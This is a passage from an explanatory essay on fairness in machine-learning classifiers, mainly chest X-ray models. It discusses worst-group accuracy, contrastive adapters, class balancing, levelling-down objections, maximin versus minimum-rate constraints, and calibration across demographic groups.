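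These scores reflect the imbalance between ill and healthy patients more than any link between illness and demographics. About 90% of the X-rays show an illness, ranging from 88% to 91% across the six combinations of race and sex, so a patient's race and sex barely help predict the label. A classifier that labeled every patient ill would have an average accuracy of 90.5% on the test set and a worst-group accuracy of zero, almost exactly the vision transformer's zero-shot result.

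That may also explain why contrastive adapting did poorly. If the initial predictions label nearly everyone ill, almost no healthy patients are correctly classified, so there are few positives to pull the misclassified healthy patients towards. Zhang and Ré's resampling would make this worse, because it samples only as many misclassified examples of a class as there are correctly classified ones, so the healthy class would almost disappear from the cross-entropy batches. This is a guess, because You and colleagues do not report which initial predictions they used for the adapter.

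Sampling ill and healthy patients equally is a much simpler method that works well on the same data. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks on CheXpert without using race or sex, either in training or to choose the final model. Ordinary training scored 41.7% on the worst group, and equal sampling raised that to 74.3%. Much of Group DRO's advantage over the adapter may therefore come from balancing the classes, which doesn't require demographic labels.

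Yang and colleagues also tested attribute imbalance, where some groups are scarce but group membership barely predicts the label. This is a common demographic problem, and existing methods barely helped. On another chest X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, ordinary training scored 68.6% on the worst group, and the best of 16 alternatives scored 68.7%. They did not test contrastive adapters, but those rely on the model's errors being concentrated in the neglected group, which is less likely when no cue misleads the model.

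### Newer tests on medical models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined other ways of adapting medical models. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three small classifiers on a frozen image encoder called Rad-DINO. One was linear, one had a hidden layer like the adapters discussed here, and one combined features from several layers of the encoder. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

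For pneumonia, AUROC rose from 0.791 with the linear classifier to 0.812 with the hidden layer and 0.855 with features from several layers. Gaps by race and sex grew for some diseases and narrowed for others.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how well the adapted features predicted a patient's race. Features from the encoder's early layers predicted race least well but produced the largest performance gaps. On Waterbirds, by contrast, networks whose embeddings carried less information about the background usually did better on the worst group. Removing information about race from an embedding therefore may not make a diagnosis fairer.

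Results for vision-language models are also mixed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models without further training and found fairly small gaps by sex and race, except for Asian patients, whose scores were often much higher or much lower. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), the gender gap in F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 2.5 to 12.6 points across models after full fine-tuning. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made fairness worse for every method it compared.

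*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on where the gaps come from. The researchers trained 117 linear chest X-ray classifiers on frozen features from nine encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in the validation data. At each of two hospitals, no classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But at the shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly between these groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

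For such a model, adjusting the threshold may help more than training an adapter to rearrange the embeddings. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this, and separate thresholds would require knowing each patient's group. They also warn that a non-significant difference does not prove equal performance. At the first hospital, an AUROC difference of up to about 0.08 could typically have gone undetected.

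### Can a smaller gap help nobody?

A gap between groups can also close because results get worse for the better-served group. If a screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, making it miss more cancers in the first group would equalize the rates without helping anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this concern, known as the levelling-down objection, to the philosophers Parfit and Crisp.

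In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods equalise a metric by lowering performance for some groups without helping the disadvantaged group. They object to these losses, which in medicine harm patients directly and may also show a lack of equal concern for the people affected.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one method for removing demographic information from X-rays cut the AUROC gap between age groups from 0.052 to 0.019. But the worst age group's AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.490, slightly below chance. Another set of results listed for the same method has a worst-group score of 0.765 and a gap of 0.022, so the drop is not inevitable.

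The usual reply to the worry about levelling down is that worst-group accuracy itself must rise. This guards against the purest form of levelling down, since lowering the other groups' accuracy can't raise the minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) connects this rule to maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Contrastive adapters do raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The robustness gap, which Zhang and Ré also report, would not be enough by itself, because it can shrink when the other groups do worse.

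Maximin still permits a large loss for one group in exchange for a small gain for the worst-off group. If one model scores 90% and 70% on two groups and another scores 72% and 71%, maximin selects the second. Zhang and Ré's selection rule would too, because it ignores the average.

CivilComments also shows that worst-group accuracy can rise without benefiting people of any identity. The dataset puts toxic and harmless comments about the same people in separate groups. For instance, an adapter can raise worst-group accuracy by catching more abuse of Muslims while flagging far more harmless comments about them. Whether Muslims are better off depends on how much each kind of error harms them, which accuracy doesn't measure.

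Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group:

$$\max_f\ \text{average accuracy}(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{rate}_g(f) \ge r \ \text{ for every group } g$$

The rate can be whichever one matters most in the application, such as the share of cancers found. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) draws the same contrast with minimax fairness, which counts only inaccuracy or high loss as harm. Someone still has to choose $r$, but others can then debate the choice.

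### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has listed. In You and colleagues' version of CheXpert, 38% of the X-rays belong to patients whose race is "Other", a category that combines Asian patients with many others. Combining them could hide a problem. Across all hospitals, one of Lotfinia and colleagues' classifiers raised false alarms for collapsed lungs in 34 of 100 Asian patients' X-rays, against 11 of 100 for Hispanic or Latino patients. You and colleagues' groups also leave out age, although 64 of Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 classifiers had AUROCs that differed significantly by age within hospitals.

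Failures can also go unnoticed where groups overlap. The CheXpert groups combine race with sex, but the CivilComments groups treat each identity separately, so high scores for comments about women and comments about Black people could hide a low score for comments about Black women. Finer groups contain fewer examples, which makes their accuracy estimates less precise. The CheXpert test set has only 94 X-rays of Black women without an illness, so an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

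Worst-group accuracy also treats all errors alike. A group accuracy of 70% could mean that a system misses 30% of sick patients or that it sends 30% of healthy ones for unnecessary tests. It also doesn't show how likely a given prediction is to be correct. Suppose a CheXpert classifier is right about 70% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones in every group, which would beat Group DRO's worst-group score. Of 1,000 patients, about 905 are ill and 95 healthy. The classifier would label about 67 of the healthy patients and 272 of the ill ones as healthy, so 80% of the people it cleared would be ill. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct.

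A model should also be calibrated within each group, so that among patients given a 90% probability of illness, about 90% are ill. Worst-group accuracy counts only the final answers, so it doesn't change if the model is far too confident about one group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) examined calibration on CheXpert for 14 groups based on race and sex, using predicted race and sex in place of the recorded ones. For two of its models, the method could guarantee only that calibration errors for the true groups stayed within about 0.11 and 0.12, respectively, so the models could still be noticeably overconfident about some patients. A contrastive adapter's probabilities would need the same check before anyone used them to decide who gets a follow-up scan.
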